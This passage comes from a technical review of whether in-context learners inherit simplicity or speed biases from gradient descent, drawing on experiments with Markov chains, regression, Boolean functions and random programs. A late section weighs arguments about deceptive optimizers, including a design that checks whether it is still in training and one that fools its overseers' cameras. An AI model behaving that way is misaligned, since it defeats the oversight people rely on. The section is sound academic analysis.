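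### Training on the complex class alone

Removing the simple tasks from training better tests where the preference comes from. Deora and colleagues trained one network only on order-3 chains and another only on order-2 chains, then gave both order-1 sequences. Each network's predictions were closest to the statistics of the order it had trained on, not to bigram statistics. Likewise, a regression network trained only on full-length weight vectors still used the full-length solution when half of the inputs were irrelevant.

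This is the best evidence that the preference comes from the training tasks. If transformers or gradient descent had a strong built-in preference for short memory, it should have appeared here, because nothing in the prompts contradicted it. The comparison only shows which statistics were closest, so it could have missed a weak preference.

Deora and colleagues gave order-2 sequences to a network trained on orders 1 and 3. Exact inference on that training mixture would treat these sequences as order 3, because training included no order-2 chains. The network's predictions were instead about equally close to the order-2 and order-3 statistics. The relative gap between the two was 0.11, compared with gaps of 1.6 and 1.1 between the best and second-best match on the two orders in its training data. This might reflect a slight additional preference for the simpler explanation, or just an imprecise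 approximation on unfamiliar sequences.

### Unequal proportions and incomplete learning

Deora and colleagues also varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. Even at 10%, the network used bigram statistics for order-1 sequences. Exact inference would make the same choice, because a prior of 10% lowers the log-odds by only 2.2 and the evidence from 300 symbols is far larger. The result therefore need not reflect a strong preference for simplicity.

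At the high end, by contrast, the network had increasing difficulty learning tetragram statistics as order-3 sequences became rarer, and it tended to make bigram-like predictions for those sequences too. Exact inference would still recognize order 3 after 300 symbols, even with a prior of 10%. The network's bias toward the simple class therefore exceeds what the training mixture justifies, and this is the clearest case of such a bias in these experiments.

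The effect probably reflects incomplete learning, because larger batches reduced it and the number of steps needed to learn tetragram statistics grew with the imbalance. Capacity matters too. With equal shares, a six-layer network with activation vectors of width 30 learned only the bigram statistics, while all wider ones learned both. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, needed much more capacity than transformers to tell the orders apart.

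But incomplete learning doesn't always favour the simple class. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on 20-dimensional regression tasks, half with all weights nonzero (dense) and half with only three nonzero (sparse). After training, it used ordinary least squares, which ignores sparsity, for both. The dense outputs had a variance of 20 and the sparse outputs a variance of 3, so the dense tasks dominated the squared error. Either scaling both kinds to the same variance or raising the share of sparse tasks to 87% solved the problem. The order in which a network learns the classes seems to depend at least partly on how much each contributes to the loss.

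Panwar and colleagues found that the network closely matched the training proportions where training had succeeded. They repeated their experiment on tasks whose first weight is either $3$ or $-3$, this time with two thirds of the tasks using $3$ and one third using $-3$. Before the network saw any examples, its implied first weight was about $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$. It stayed there when the first input was always zero, since the examples then gave no information about the sign. The two classes are equally complex, so this result concerns only how the network uses proportions. Deora and colleagues' nested classes have not been tested as exactly.

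### Low and high frequencies

Networks trained by gradient descent on a single function tend to fit its low frequencies first, a tendency called spectral bias. Panwar and colleagues tested whether in-context learners share it. Their functions were sums of a constant and sine and cosine waves at frequencies 1 to 10, with all 21 coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian. They gave the trained network a few points of a function, collected its predictions at many other inputs, and used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in those predictions.

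With two examples, all ten frequencies were about equally strong in the network's predictions. With 21 examples from a function that contained only frequencies up to 4, the higher frequencies were nearly absent. The Bayes-optimal predictor here uses the shortest coefficient vector that fits the points. The network's predictions followed it closely, and those of larger networks were closer still. The network in this experiment showed no preference for low frequencies, which the training tasks gave it no reason to favour.

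Panwar and colleagues then drew the highest frequency of each function at random from 1 to 10, so every training function included frequency 1 but only a tenth included frequency 10. With few examples, the new network clearly favoured low frequencies. When they reversed the imbalance by fixing the highest frequency at 5 and varying the lowest, the resulting network favoured high frequencies. The direction of the preference therefore came from the training tasks.

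The strength of this preference is less certain. For the mixture that favoured low frequencies, Panwar and colleagues compared the network's error with the errors of two least-squares fits, one using the correct highest frequency and one using all ten. The network's error was between the two, as a Bayesian average's might be, but they did not compute that average. Outer training was much slower on the reversed mixture than on the low-frequency one, and it failed when the reversed mixture had frequencies up to 10. So outer training may find some in-context learners more easily than others, even if those it finds have no low-frequency preference of their own.

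### Boolean functions

Earlier work on Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to 0 or 1, shows a similar difference between the two learners. In ordinary training, a network learns a single function from its examples. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured simplicity by sensitivity, which is how likely flipping one input bit is to change the output. Transformers with random weights tended to compute low-sensitivity functions, and trained transformers reached functions of lower sensitivity than trained LSTMs did. Transformers also generalized almost perfectly on sparse functions, which depend on only a few bits, even when the labels were noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the same bias makes transformers less able to learn Boolean functions when the inputs are noisy.

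In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts that each gave examples of a new function. The table shows accuracy on the last input of the prompt. A conjunction is true when every bit in some set has the required value, and a 3-term DNF is true when at least one of three conjunctions is true. A parity is 1 when an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. The feedforward network was trained separately, by gradient descent on the examples in a single prompt.

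| Task | Examples | Transformer, in context | Feedforward network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 28 bits | 70 | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| 3-term DNF, 28 bits | 100 | 95.2% | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 140 | 53.7% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 140 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 49.2% |

The third row shows a large departure from Bayes-optimal prediction. There are only 45 parities of two bits out of ten, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about ten examples should be enough to identify the right one. After 140 examples, the transformer still did hardly better than chance. A bias toward low sensitivity does not explain this well, because a two-bit parity ignores eight of its ten inputs.

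The network could use a parity when the prompt made it easy to identify. When every training and test prompt began with a teaching sequence (the shortest list of examples that only one function in the class fits), accuracy on the later inputs was perfect, even for sparse parities. The difficulty was therefore finding a learner that can identify a parity from random examples. No simpler class competed with parities in this training, so the failure shows a limit of outer training and gives little evidence about which hypotheses the in-context learner would favour.

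A transformer trained on random examples of conjunctions also departed from exact inference. After a teaching sequence had left only one possible function, a Bayesian learner would have been certain, but the transformer still needed more examples. When half of the training prompts began with teaching sequences, a single network did nearly optimally on prompts with and without them.

### GPT-4 on ambiguous examples

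In the same paper, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other pretrained models on conjunctions and on majority functions, which output the most common value among the relevant bits. With up to seven bits, the models predicted at least as well as the nearest-neighbour method. They were clearly learning from the examples, but the result does not show which function they choose when several fit.

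Deora and colleagues tested the choice between simple and complex explanations with strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex rule took the majority of three bits. In one set of prompts, both rules gave the same label for every example but different labels for the query. Across 50 prompts per condition, GPT-4's answers mostly followed the simple rule.

This shows that GPT-4 has a preference, but not whether the preference is inherited from its training data or additional to it. Nobody knows how often rules like these occur in that data, so there is no Bayesian answer to compare GPT-4's choices with. The simple rule also always copied the first bit, and GPT-4 might favour that position for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Varying which bit the simple rule copies would test this.

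In a second set of prompts, Deora and colleagues used examples on which the two rules disagreed, and GPT-4's answers agreed more with the majority rule. They conclude that GPT-4 uses the complex function when the simple one cannot explain the examples. But because the labels are binary, whenever the rules disagree, the label under the majority rule is the opposite of the first bit. This holds for both the examples and the query. Flipping the first bit therefore explains all of these prompts and gives the same answer as the majority rule, so GPT-4 may never have used the majority rule.

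## Whether the training loss rewards short descriptions or cheap computation

In the experiments with nested classes and with high and low frequencies, the kind of hypothesis the learner preferred depended mostly on the training tasks. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect simple explanations. It argues that training a network to predict the next item in a sequence is the same as training it to compress sequences, and that a learner has to infer simple models to compress well.

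### Next-token loss as a code length

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, applies to datasets as well as to predictors. For a large dataset $D$, the shortest program roughly consists of a description of the process $p$ that generated the data, followed by the data in a code suited to $p$. Such a code spends $-\log_2 p(d)$ bits on an item of probability $p(d)$, so

$$K(D) \approx K(p) - \log_2 p(D).$$

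A learner that minimizes only its training error reduces the second term and ignores the first, which nobody can compute. Prequential coding gets around this. The sender and the receiver share a learning algorithm $T$. The sender fits a model to the first $i$ items and uses it to encode item $i+1$. The receiver has already decoded the first $i$ items and can fit the same model, so the sender never has to transmit it. The total length is

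$$L(D;T) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{T(d_1,\dots,d_i)}(d_{i+1}).$$

A learner that generalizes from few items has a short code. In an in-context learner, $T$ is the network with its weights frozen, and the activations hold the fitted model. The summed log loss on a sequence is then exactly the code length $L$, so outer training optimizes the learner for the shortest average code.

This identity is sound, but it does not yet say which models count as simple. Let $\xi$ again be the Bayes-optimal mixture of the training tasks, and let $w_\mu$ be the share of task $\mu$ in training. Since $\xi(D) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(D)$,

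$$-\log_2 \xi(D) \le -\log_2 \mu(D) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The first term on the right measures fit. The second takes the place of complexity, but it depends only on how rare the task was in training. A task that made up a thousandth of training adds at most 10 bits, and one that made up half adds at most 1 bit, however long their formulas are.

### The same sequences under different priors

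Laplace's rule, the add-one rule from the urn setting, shows how much this matters. It is Bayes-optimal for coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the sequence 1111, it gives the symbols probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. These multiply to 1/5, so encoding the sequence takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. The sequence 1010 also has a simple pattern, but it takes more bits because no coin bias makes alternation likely. Its symbols get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which multiply to 1/30. Encoding it therefore takes 4.9 bits, more than the 4 bits needed to write down the symbols with no learner.

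The table compares this learner with two others. One applies Laplace's rule separately to the symbols that follow a 1 and those that follow a 0. The other applies it to whether each symbol differs from the one before. Both give the first symbol a probability of 1/2.

| Learner | 1111 | 1010 | 16 ones | 16 alternating symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts symbols | 2.3 bits | 4.9 bits | 4.1 bits | 17.7 bits |
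| Counts what follows each symbol | 3.0 bits | 3.6 bits | 5.0 bits | 7.2 bits |
| Counts changes | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits | 5.0 bits | 5.0 bits |

Each of these learners is Bayes-optimal for some task distribution, so the same loss could produce any of them.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured this dependence in trained transformers. They trained one on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors. Estimating an arbitrary bias takes about three bits, compared with at most one for telling two coins apart.

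Another of their tests used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of coordinates that change independently. They trained a transformer with one fixed table of pairs, then tested it with the labels shuffled. Describing the shuffle takes at most 296 bits, once per sequence. But training had never included shuffles, so by their calculation the Bayesian predictor's loss should stay about 2.24 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knows the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.31 bits per symbol above it. The transformer could not use the short description of the sequences because its prior gave that description no weight.

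### The length of the learner itself

The receiver also needs the learning algorithm $T$, so the full bound on $K(D)$ is $L(D;T) + K(T)$. The loss does not include $K(T)$. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on many datasets keeps this term low, because a learner cannot do well by memorizing a single dataset.

A predictor can still do well by memorizing a list of tasks, as in the regression experiments. Storing 16,384 vectors with eight components takes about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per number, or 0.016 bits for each of the 128 million training sequences in those experiments. If the networks had output probability distributions and used log loss, identifying one of the 16,384 vectors would take at most 14 bits per sequence, while learning an arbitrary Gaussian vector from 16 noisy examples would take about 22. Memorizing would therefore save about 8 bits per sequence, hundreds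 of times the 0.016 bits needed to store the list.

So even a loss that penalized the learner's full description length would favour memorizing here. If a simplicity bias keeps networks near ridge regression with about this many tasks, either it must penalize length far more heavily or the networks must learn far less from each sequence than an ideal learner would. Wurgaft and colleagues assume the latter in their model.

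### In-context learners that only minimize training error

To test their account, Elmoznino and colleagues trained pairs of in-context learners that differed only in the query. The standard learner was trained to predict the label of a new input. The other, which they call train-risk, was trained to reproduce the label of an input already in the prompt. To stop it from copying the label, they compressed the prompt into a short vector, from which a small network made the prediction.

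With long prompts, the two learners generalized equally well. With short ones, the standard learner did better, and its lead grew with task difficulty. The lead was small for linear regression with three inputs and larger for sums of sine waves and for a version of the game Mastermind. In another experiment, the short vector held the coefficients of a polynomial. Given 15 noisy examples of a linear or cubic function, the train-risk learner used high powers of the input to fit the noise, while the standard learner's curves stayed close to the true ones.

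Their theory predicts this, but Bayes-optimal prediction for the training tasks would look the same. Those tasks contained no higher powers, so the best predictor gives higher powers no weight. The train-risk loss does not measure predictions on new inputs, and it rewards reproducing the noise. Showing that the standard loss favours simple functions whatever the tasks would require training tasks in which simple functions are rare. Panwar and colleagues came close to this by training on a mixture of mostly high frequencies, and the network came to favour high frequencies.

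Elmoznino and colleagues also trained ordinary networks by gradient descent, each on examples from a single task. When examples were few, these networks generalized worse than the in-context learners, even with added regularization. This is partly because the in-context learners had already been trained on many related tasks, while each ordinary network started from random weights. With enough examples, the ordinary networks matched the in-context learners, and on Mastermind they outperformed them.

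In this version of Mastermind, the learner infers a secret code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6. Each example is a random guess, labelled with the number of digits in the right place and the number with the right value. There are about 1.68 million codes, so an exact Bayesian learner would need at most 20.7 bits to encode all the labels together. Its program would be short, since it only has to list the codes and discard those that contradict an example, but running it takes millions of checks. Elmoznino and colleagues similarly note that their network fits the examples in a single forward pass, while gradient descent can run indefinitely. They add that the number of activations available to store the fitted model grows with the width of a network, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

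Other failures show that the right loss isn't enough. Of the four architectures compared, only the transformer without the compression step did well on Mastermind. On sequences with hidden, changing states, that transformer did worse than state-space models, which carry a running summary from one position to the next. GPT-4, given a description of Mastermind and worked examples, did worse than both a small network trained on the game and a baseline that used only how often each label had appeared in the prompt.

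### Training on random programs

If the learner's prior follows its data, one way to make it prefer short programs is to make short programs common in training. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from 1964, predicts by averaging over all programs that could have produced the sequence so far. A program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so a universal computer $U$ assigns a sequence $x$ the probability

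$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) approximated it in *Learning Universal Predictors* by training networks on the outputs of random programs. When coin flips decide the bits of a program, each extra bit halves the chance of drawing it, so the sampling alone produces the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Suppose printing ones forever took a 10-bit program, printing 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on took a 12-bit program, and no other program mattered. The training data would then contain four times as many sequences of ones as alternating sequences, and after a single 1 the Bayes-optimal predictor would give another 1 a probability of 80%. The loss is ordinary log loss, and the simplicity prior comes entirely from the data.

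Their programming language had seven instructions and 17 output symbols. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They also proved that other sampling distributions preserve universality, provided that every program has a positive probability and a few mild conditions hold. One such distribution produced interesting programs 137 times as often. Many different priors are therefore universal, and they can disagree considerably about short sequences.

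Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and all of them beat an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction. The bound is loose because it uses only the program that produced the sequence, with redundant instructions removed, while Solomonoff induction sums over all programs with the same output. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. This fits the intended prior, but longer programs also tend to produce outputs with less visible regularity, which would be harder for any compressor to compress. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that good compression is compatible with a $2^{-\ell(p)}$ prior over programs but does not establish one.

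The Bayes-optimal predictor is computable for Markov sources whose memory varies with the recent symbols, which allowed a more exact comparison. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched this predictor or came close, which is good evidence for Bayesian averaging over a restricted class of programs. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained directly on the Markov sources or the algorithmic tasks failed to generalize from sequences of 256 symbols to sequences of 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks reproduce the universality of Solomonoff induction.

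A nearly optimal loss would not guarantee it either. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected loss on whole sequences exceeds the optimum by $\eta$ bits. Averaged over the training tasks, this adds an error of order $\eta$. On a single task $\mu$, however, it can add an error of order

$$\frac{\eta}{w_\mu} \approx \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}.$$

They show that the bound is tight by constructing a predictor that stops predicting after a rare opening. If an opening has probability $2^{-20}$ and a binary predictor guesses uniformly for the next 256 symbols, the average loss rises by at most 0.00024 bits, yet the predictor is useless on the task that always starts this way. So a low average loss mainly confirms the prior on common tasks, which in this training are those with short programs. The bound is a worst case and does not show that networks fail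 on rare tasks, but the network of Deora and colleagues did fail in this way when order-3 chains were rare.

### A limit on computation and a price for it

None of these losses includes the time a prediction takes. A transformer runs the same number of layers whether the examples are easy or hard, and a learner that finished its computation halfway through the layers would get the same loss as one that used every layer to make the same predictions. The architecture does set a limit, because the network cannot carry out a procedure that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow. A speed prior, by contrast, penalizes a hypothesis for every additional step, even within that limit.

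The table shows the difference for three invented programs that fit the examples equally well. The graded prior gives each program a weight of $2^{-\ell}/t$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits and $t$ its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of length does.

| Program | Share by length alone | Share with a limit of 1,000 steps | Share with a graded penalty |
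|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, 5,000 steps | 79% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 bits, 900 steps | 20% | 94% | 28% |
| 14 bits, 30 steps | 1% | 6% | 52% |

Grau-Moya and colleagues set a limit of this kind by stopping their data-generating programs after 1,000 steps. A network trained on that data should weight a 30-step program and a 900-step program only by their code length, provided it can compute both outputs.

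It is hard to tell from a transformer's number of layers whether it can simulate many programs for 1,000 steps each. Simulating the steps one after another would take about 1,000 layers, plus enough width to run the programs side by side. But transformers can do some computations with fewer layers than steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result that a network can simulate $T$ steps of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, with a depth proportional to $\log T$. Writing out intermediate steps also gives a model more sequential computation, because each new symbol starts another forward pass.

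### What shallower networks compute

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) varied the depth of transformers trained on regression tasks with eight inputs, Gaussian weights and no noise. They compared each network with textbook algorithms on prompts with too few examples to determine the weights, where the Bayes-optimal answer is again the shortest weight vector that fits the examples.

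| Depth | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | One step of gradient descent (still a poor match) |
| 2 to 4 layers | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more layers | Least squares, choosing the shortest vector |

All the networks had the same task distribution, so the change came from what they could compute. The middle row shows that a prior inferred from outputs can be misleading. Without noise, the tasks don't require ridge regression's extra shrinkage, so the shallow networks appear to prefer small weights more strongly than their training implies.

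Stopping an iterative method early produces this kind of shrinkage. After four gradient steps of size 0.5 from zero, the estimate contains 94% of the least-squares weight in a direction where the loss has curvature 1, but only 19% in a direction with curvature 0.1. After 40 steps, the weight in the low-curvature direction reaches 87%. A limit on computation can therefore look like a preference for simple hypotheses, though Akyürek and colleagues do not show that their networks with two to four layers worked this way.

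Other results depend on which algorithm the layers carry out. Zhao describes depth as computation time, with successive layers acting as successive optimization steps. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) explains that the number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Newton's method for inverting a matrix is much faster because it squares the remaining error at every step. Starting from an error of 0.9, it reaches about 0.001 in six steps, while a method that multiplies the error by 0.9 at each step takes 64.

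*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that trained transformers behave more like Newton's method than gradient descent. Predictions read out from successive layers matched successive Newton iterations and improved much faster than gradient descent would. The loss does not penalize computation, but because the number of layers is limited, a method that gains more accuracy per layer has an advantage. That advantage disappears once further steps no longer reduce the error, whereas a speed prior would still favour the faster method.

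Limited depth doesn't always make a learner look simpler. In one experiment by Feder and Urbanke, 16 symbols stood for pairs of coordinates with 2 and 8 values, and a new hidden table assigned the pairs to symbols in every sequence. Ignoring the pairs means estimating a Markov chain with 240 free parameters. Using them reduces this to 58 parameters plus a table that takes about 44 bits to describe, but the learner has to work out which symbols belong together. After 1,024 symbols, the losses of two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. The excess was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and 0.038 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor.

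The two-layer networks thus performed about as well as a learner with the longer description and the easier computation. Eight-layer networks reached 0.040 bits, but they also trained on four times as many sequences, so the experiment does not isolate depth. Still, networks with limited computation showed too much shrinkage in regression and missed a compact structure here. Neither result shows a graded penalty on running time. A test for such a penalty would need two hypotheses that are equally common in training and fit the prompt equally well but take different numbers of steps to compute. The network would also need more than enough layers for both. A Bayesian learner would give the two hypotheses equal weight.

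### Arguments about learned optimizers

AI safety researchers have argued about these priors because they want to know which learners outer training is likely to produce, a question that grew out of the work on learned optimization. Gradient descent takes a few lines to specify and an enormous amount of computation to run. If only length mattered, training would therefore seem quite likely to produce a network that contained its own training procedure, or perhaps even one that learned better than that procedure. Such a network would seem very unlikely if only running time mattered, because a forward pass uses far less computation than training does. Those who consider speed the better guide add that many simple methods can turn extra computation into better optimization, but few can get the same improvement from extra code without a lot of computation.

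The opposing argument is that ordinary training doesn't select for speed. The network can't learn procedures that don't fit in it. Among those that fit, regularization favours circuits with fewer or smaller weights, and any advantage for fast ones is a side effect. On this view, the limit on what fits would matter more than regularization only if good solutions barely fitted.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports the part about regularization. It proves that minimizing the loss plus a suitably scaled penalty on weight size compresses the data asymptotically as well as the best combination of model length and fit. The proof concerns the global minimum, for tasks of ever-growing complexity, so gradient descent on a practical network may behave differently. The penalty also applies to the whole network, not to the hypotheses it evaluates while processing a prompt.

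The depth experiments are relevant to both arguments. One layer was too few for least squares, so a limit on depth can determine which learner training produces. But when more layers were available, networks learned a method faster than gradient descent, even without an explicit penalty on running time. The computation gradient descent requires is therefore a poor guide to how much an in-context learner needs.

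A second argument concerns deceptive optimizers, which in this literature are networks that pursue the training objective only as a means to some other objective, for example because they expect training to change them otherwise. One proposal is that a mixed prior, which penalizes both length and running time, would disfavour such networks. The argument compares three designs that contain the same general-purpose optimizer. The honest design stores the training objective. A slow deceptive design stores a simpler objective and works out the training objective each time. A fast deceptive design stores both objectives and a check for whether it is still in training.

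Suppose storing the training objective takes 1,000 bits, storing the simpler one takes 100, and storing the check takes 50. Working out the training objective takes a million steps, and running the check takes 10.

| Design | Extra length | Extra steps | Cost by length alone | Cost at 1 bit per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow deceptive | 100 bits | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
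| Fast deceptive | 1,150 bits | 10 | 1,150 | 1,150 |

The fast deceptive design is both longer and slower than the honest one. The slow deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but also slower, so which of these two is favored depends on how heavily running time is penalized relative to length. The time penalty can easily be too small to favor the honest design. Under the graded prior from the earlier table, doubling the total running time adds a penalty of only one bit, and the slow deceptive design would be favored by about 899 bits.

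Critics object first that the comparison treats the shared optimizer as a component into which any objective can be inserted, although nobody has shown that gradient descent builds networks that way. If the objective consists of many heuristics spread through the network, the three penalties cannot be separated. Another objection is that a highly capable optimizer might work out the training objective with very little computation, which would remove the time penalty on the slow deceptive design. Defenders reply that an honest network could then save the same storage by working out what its training calls for and doing that. Which version is shorter depends on the language used to write down the objectives.

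The argument also does not address some failures. A network that learned to fool the cameras its overseers rely on would be pursuing its training objective directly, so it would not be penalized for deception. Deception could also arise early in training and persist, regardless of which finished networks the prior favours. A strong enough speed penalty favours lookup tables, which are quick to consult but generalize badly.

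The objection closest to in-context learning is that the programs a fast learner finds need not be fast themselves. For example, a simple search could add one program from a list in every round and run each program already added for one more step. A program in place $i$ that needs $t$ steps finishes in round $i + t - 1$. If the list runs from short to long, a program of $\ell$ bits is at roughly place $2^\ell$. The search therefore finds a 10-bit program that takes 100,000 steps about ten times sooner, counted in rounds, than a 20-bit program that takes 10 steps. An outer process that selected this search for its speed would produce a learner that strongly prefers short, slow programs over long, fast ones.

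The experiments with in-context learners do not test the arguments about deception, because the networks only predict and have no separate objective to conceal. They are relevant to whether learners inherit the biases of outer training. Where outer training seemed to favour compact learners, as in regression above the task-diversity threshold, the resulting learners still had priors that followed the population of tasks. None of the experiments penalized running time during outer training, so they do not test whether learners inherit a speed prior.

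## Meta-trained networks and ordinary gradient training on the same tasks

If meta-trained networks inherit the biases of gradient descent, they should learn a problem in context in much the same way as an ordinary network learns it by gradient descent. Ordinary networks learn some parts of a problem long before others, so the two can be compared by the order in which they learn those parts. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, made this comparison for three kinds of problem where earlier work had described the order in ordinary training.

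For each kind of problem, Rabinowitz trained one network by gradient descent on a single problem and an LSTM on millions of different problems. The LSTM then learned new problems in context, reading the examples one at a time.

### Strong and weak modes in linear regression

In the linear problems, the input and output are both vectors, and $y = Wx$ plus a little noise for some hidden matrix $W$. Any such matrix is a sum of independent parts called singular modes:

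$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each mode takes the input's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $s_k$, which is the mode's strength, and adds the result to the output along $u_k$.

The ordinary learner was a linear network with two layers of weights. To see why such a network learns strong modes first, consider one mode by itself. Let $p$ be the first-layer weights that carry it and $q$ the second-layer weights, so that its current strength is $a = q \cdot p$. Gradient descent on half the squared error then gives

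$$\frac{da}{dt} = \big(\lVert p\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2\big)(s - a).$$

Learning speeds up as the weights grow. A weak mode needs smaller weights than a strong one, so its learning stays slow. If all weights started near zero, the learning time would be roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. In the experiment, a singular value 50 times smaller took only about 9 times as long to learn, probably because the starting weights set a minimum speed. With weights of the size Rabinowitz used, the equation gives a ratio of roughly 9 for singular values of 2.5 and 0.05.

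The LSTM's outer training covered 80 million problems of 20 examples each, with the entries of $W$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Rabinowitz used the LSTM's predictions for 100 new inputs to infer the matrix it was in effect using, much as Panwar and colleagues later recovered implied weights. The LSTM needed roughly a thousandth as many examples as the ordinary network, and it learned all the modes at nearly the same rate. A mode with a singular value 50 times smaller took 1.05 times as long to learn. At the same loss, the ordinary network had learned the strong modes and little of the weak ones, while the LSTM had learned part of every mode.

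The architecture does not explain the difference between the meta-trained and ordinary learners. When Rabinowitz trained an LSTM of the same design on a single fixed matrix, so that it learned the matrix in its weights, it learned the strong modes first. Switching the ordinary learner to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, did not change the order in which it learned the modes either.

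Bayesian inference predicts the LSTM's behaviour. With almost no noise, the Bayes-optimal estimate recovers how $W$ acts on the directions spanned by the inputs so far. In five dimensions, three random inputs span three dimensions, so the estimate contains on average 60% of every mode, strong or weak. Rabinowitz computed the exact estimate and confirmed that it recovers the modes together.

But the staggered order in ordinary training depends on having two layers. Gradient descent on a single matrix $W$, with inputs that vary equally in all directions, closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in every mode at each step, so it would learn strong and weak modes together, as the LSTM did. The experiment therefore shows that the LSTM does not learn like a deep network trained on the same problem. It does not rule out that an in-context learner performs gradient descent on a simple linear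 model, which is the usual proposal for transformers.

### Frequencies and rewards

In the nonlinear problems, each function was a sum of five sine waves with frequencies 1 to 5, equal strengths and random phases. A six-layer network trained on one function learned the low frequencies first and took 6.4 times as long to learn the fifth as the first. For the meta-trained LSTM, the ratio was 1.5, or 1.2 after correcting for the high frequencies it had not fully learned to estimate when outer training stopped. An LSTM trained on a single function also learned the low frequencies first. For the Bayesian comparison, Rabinowitz limited each phase to 16 values and averaged the resulting candidate functions, about a million in total, weighted by posterior probability. Like the meta-trained LSTM, this average acquired all the frequencies together.

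The closest counterpart with transformers is the sine-wave experiment of Panwar and colleagues. They also found a preference for low frequencies only when the training tasks favoured it, though they measured each frequency's strength rather than how long it took to learn. The linear comparison has no such counterpart in the usual transformer experiments on regression, because the outputs in those experiments are single numbers, so each task has only one singular value.

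The last kind of problem was a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees one of five contexts, chooses one of five actions, and learns only whether that action earned a reward. The correct action produced a reward 80% of the time and the others 20%, and each context had a different correct action. The ordinary learner was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Part of its preference for each action was the same in every context, so once it had learned the right action in one context, it tended to choose that action in the others and rarely tried the actions that were right there. It took about 400 times as long to learn its fifth context as its first, while the meta-trained LSTM took 4.3 times as long.

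Rabinowitz sorted the contexts by how early each was learned, so some of this delay comes from the sorting rather than from interference. Even with a separate network for each context, the last context took about twice as long to learn as the first in ordinary training, and 3.9 times as long with meta-trained LSTMs.

| Problem | Parts compared | Gradient descent | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
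| Linear regression | Singular value 50 times smaller | 9 | 1.05 |
| Nonlinear regression | Fifth frequency against first | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Bandit, one network | Fifth context against first | about 400 | 4.3 |
| Bandit, separate networks | Fifth context against first | about 2 | 3.9 |

Sharing a network multiplied the ratio by about 200 in ordinary training and by 1.1 for the LSTM. In the LSTM's outer training, the correct action for each context was chosen independently, so a Bayes-optimal learner would have treated the contexts as unrelated. The bandit result is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because Rabinowitz gave the ordinary network its shared preferences in order to produce interference, and because the control with identical architectures covered only the two regression problems.

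### Problems outside the training distribution

The LSTM failed on linear problems with singular values above the 95th percentile of those in its training, recovering a smaller share of each mode as its singular value increased. Training on matrices ten times larger raised this limit accordingly. Singular values below the training range caused no trouble.

An exact Bayesian learner with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.0001 would recover even very strong modes almost completely from a few more examples than dimensions. The LSTM's failure on large singular values therefore comes from its approximation to Bayesian inference rather than from its prior.

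Rabinowitz trained an LSTM on functions that lacked the two lowest frequencies. When test functions contained those frequencies, the LSTM did not fit them at all. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks would also ignore them, because it gives them no prior weight. Ordinary training learns these frequencies first, so the training tasks gave the LSTM a bias that contradicts the usual bias of gradient descent.

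### The order in which outer training builds the learner

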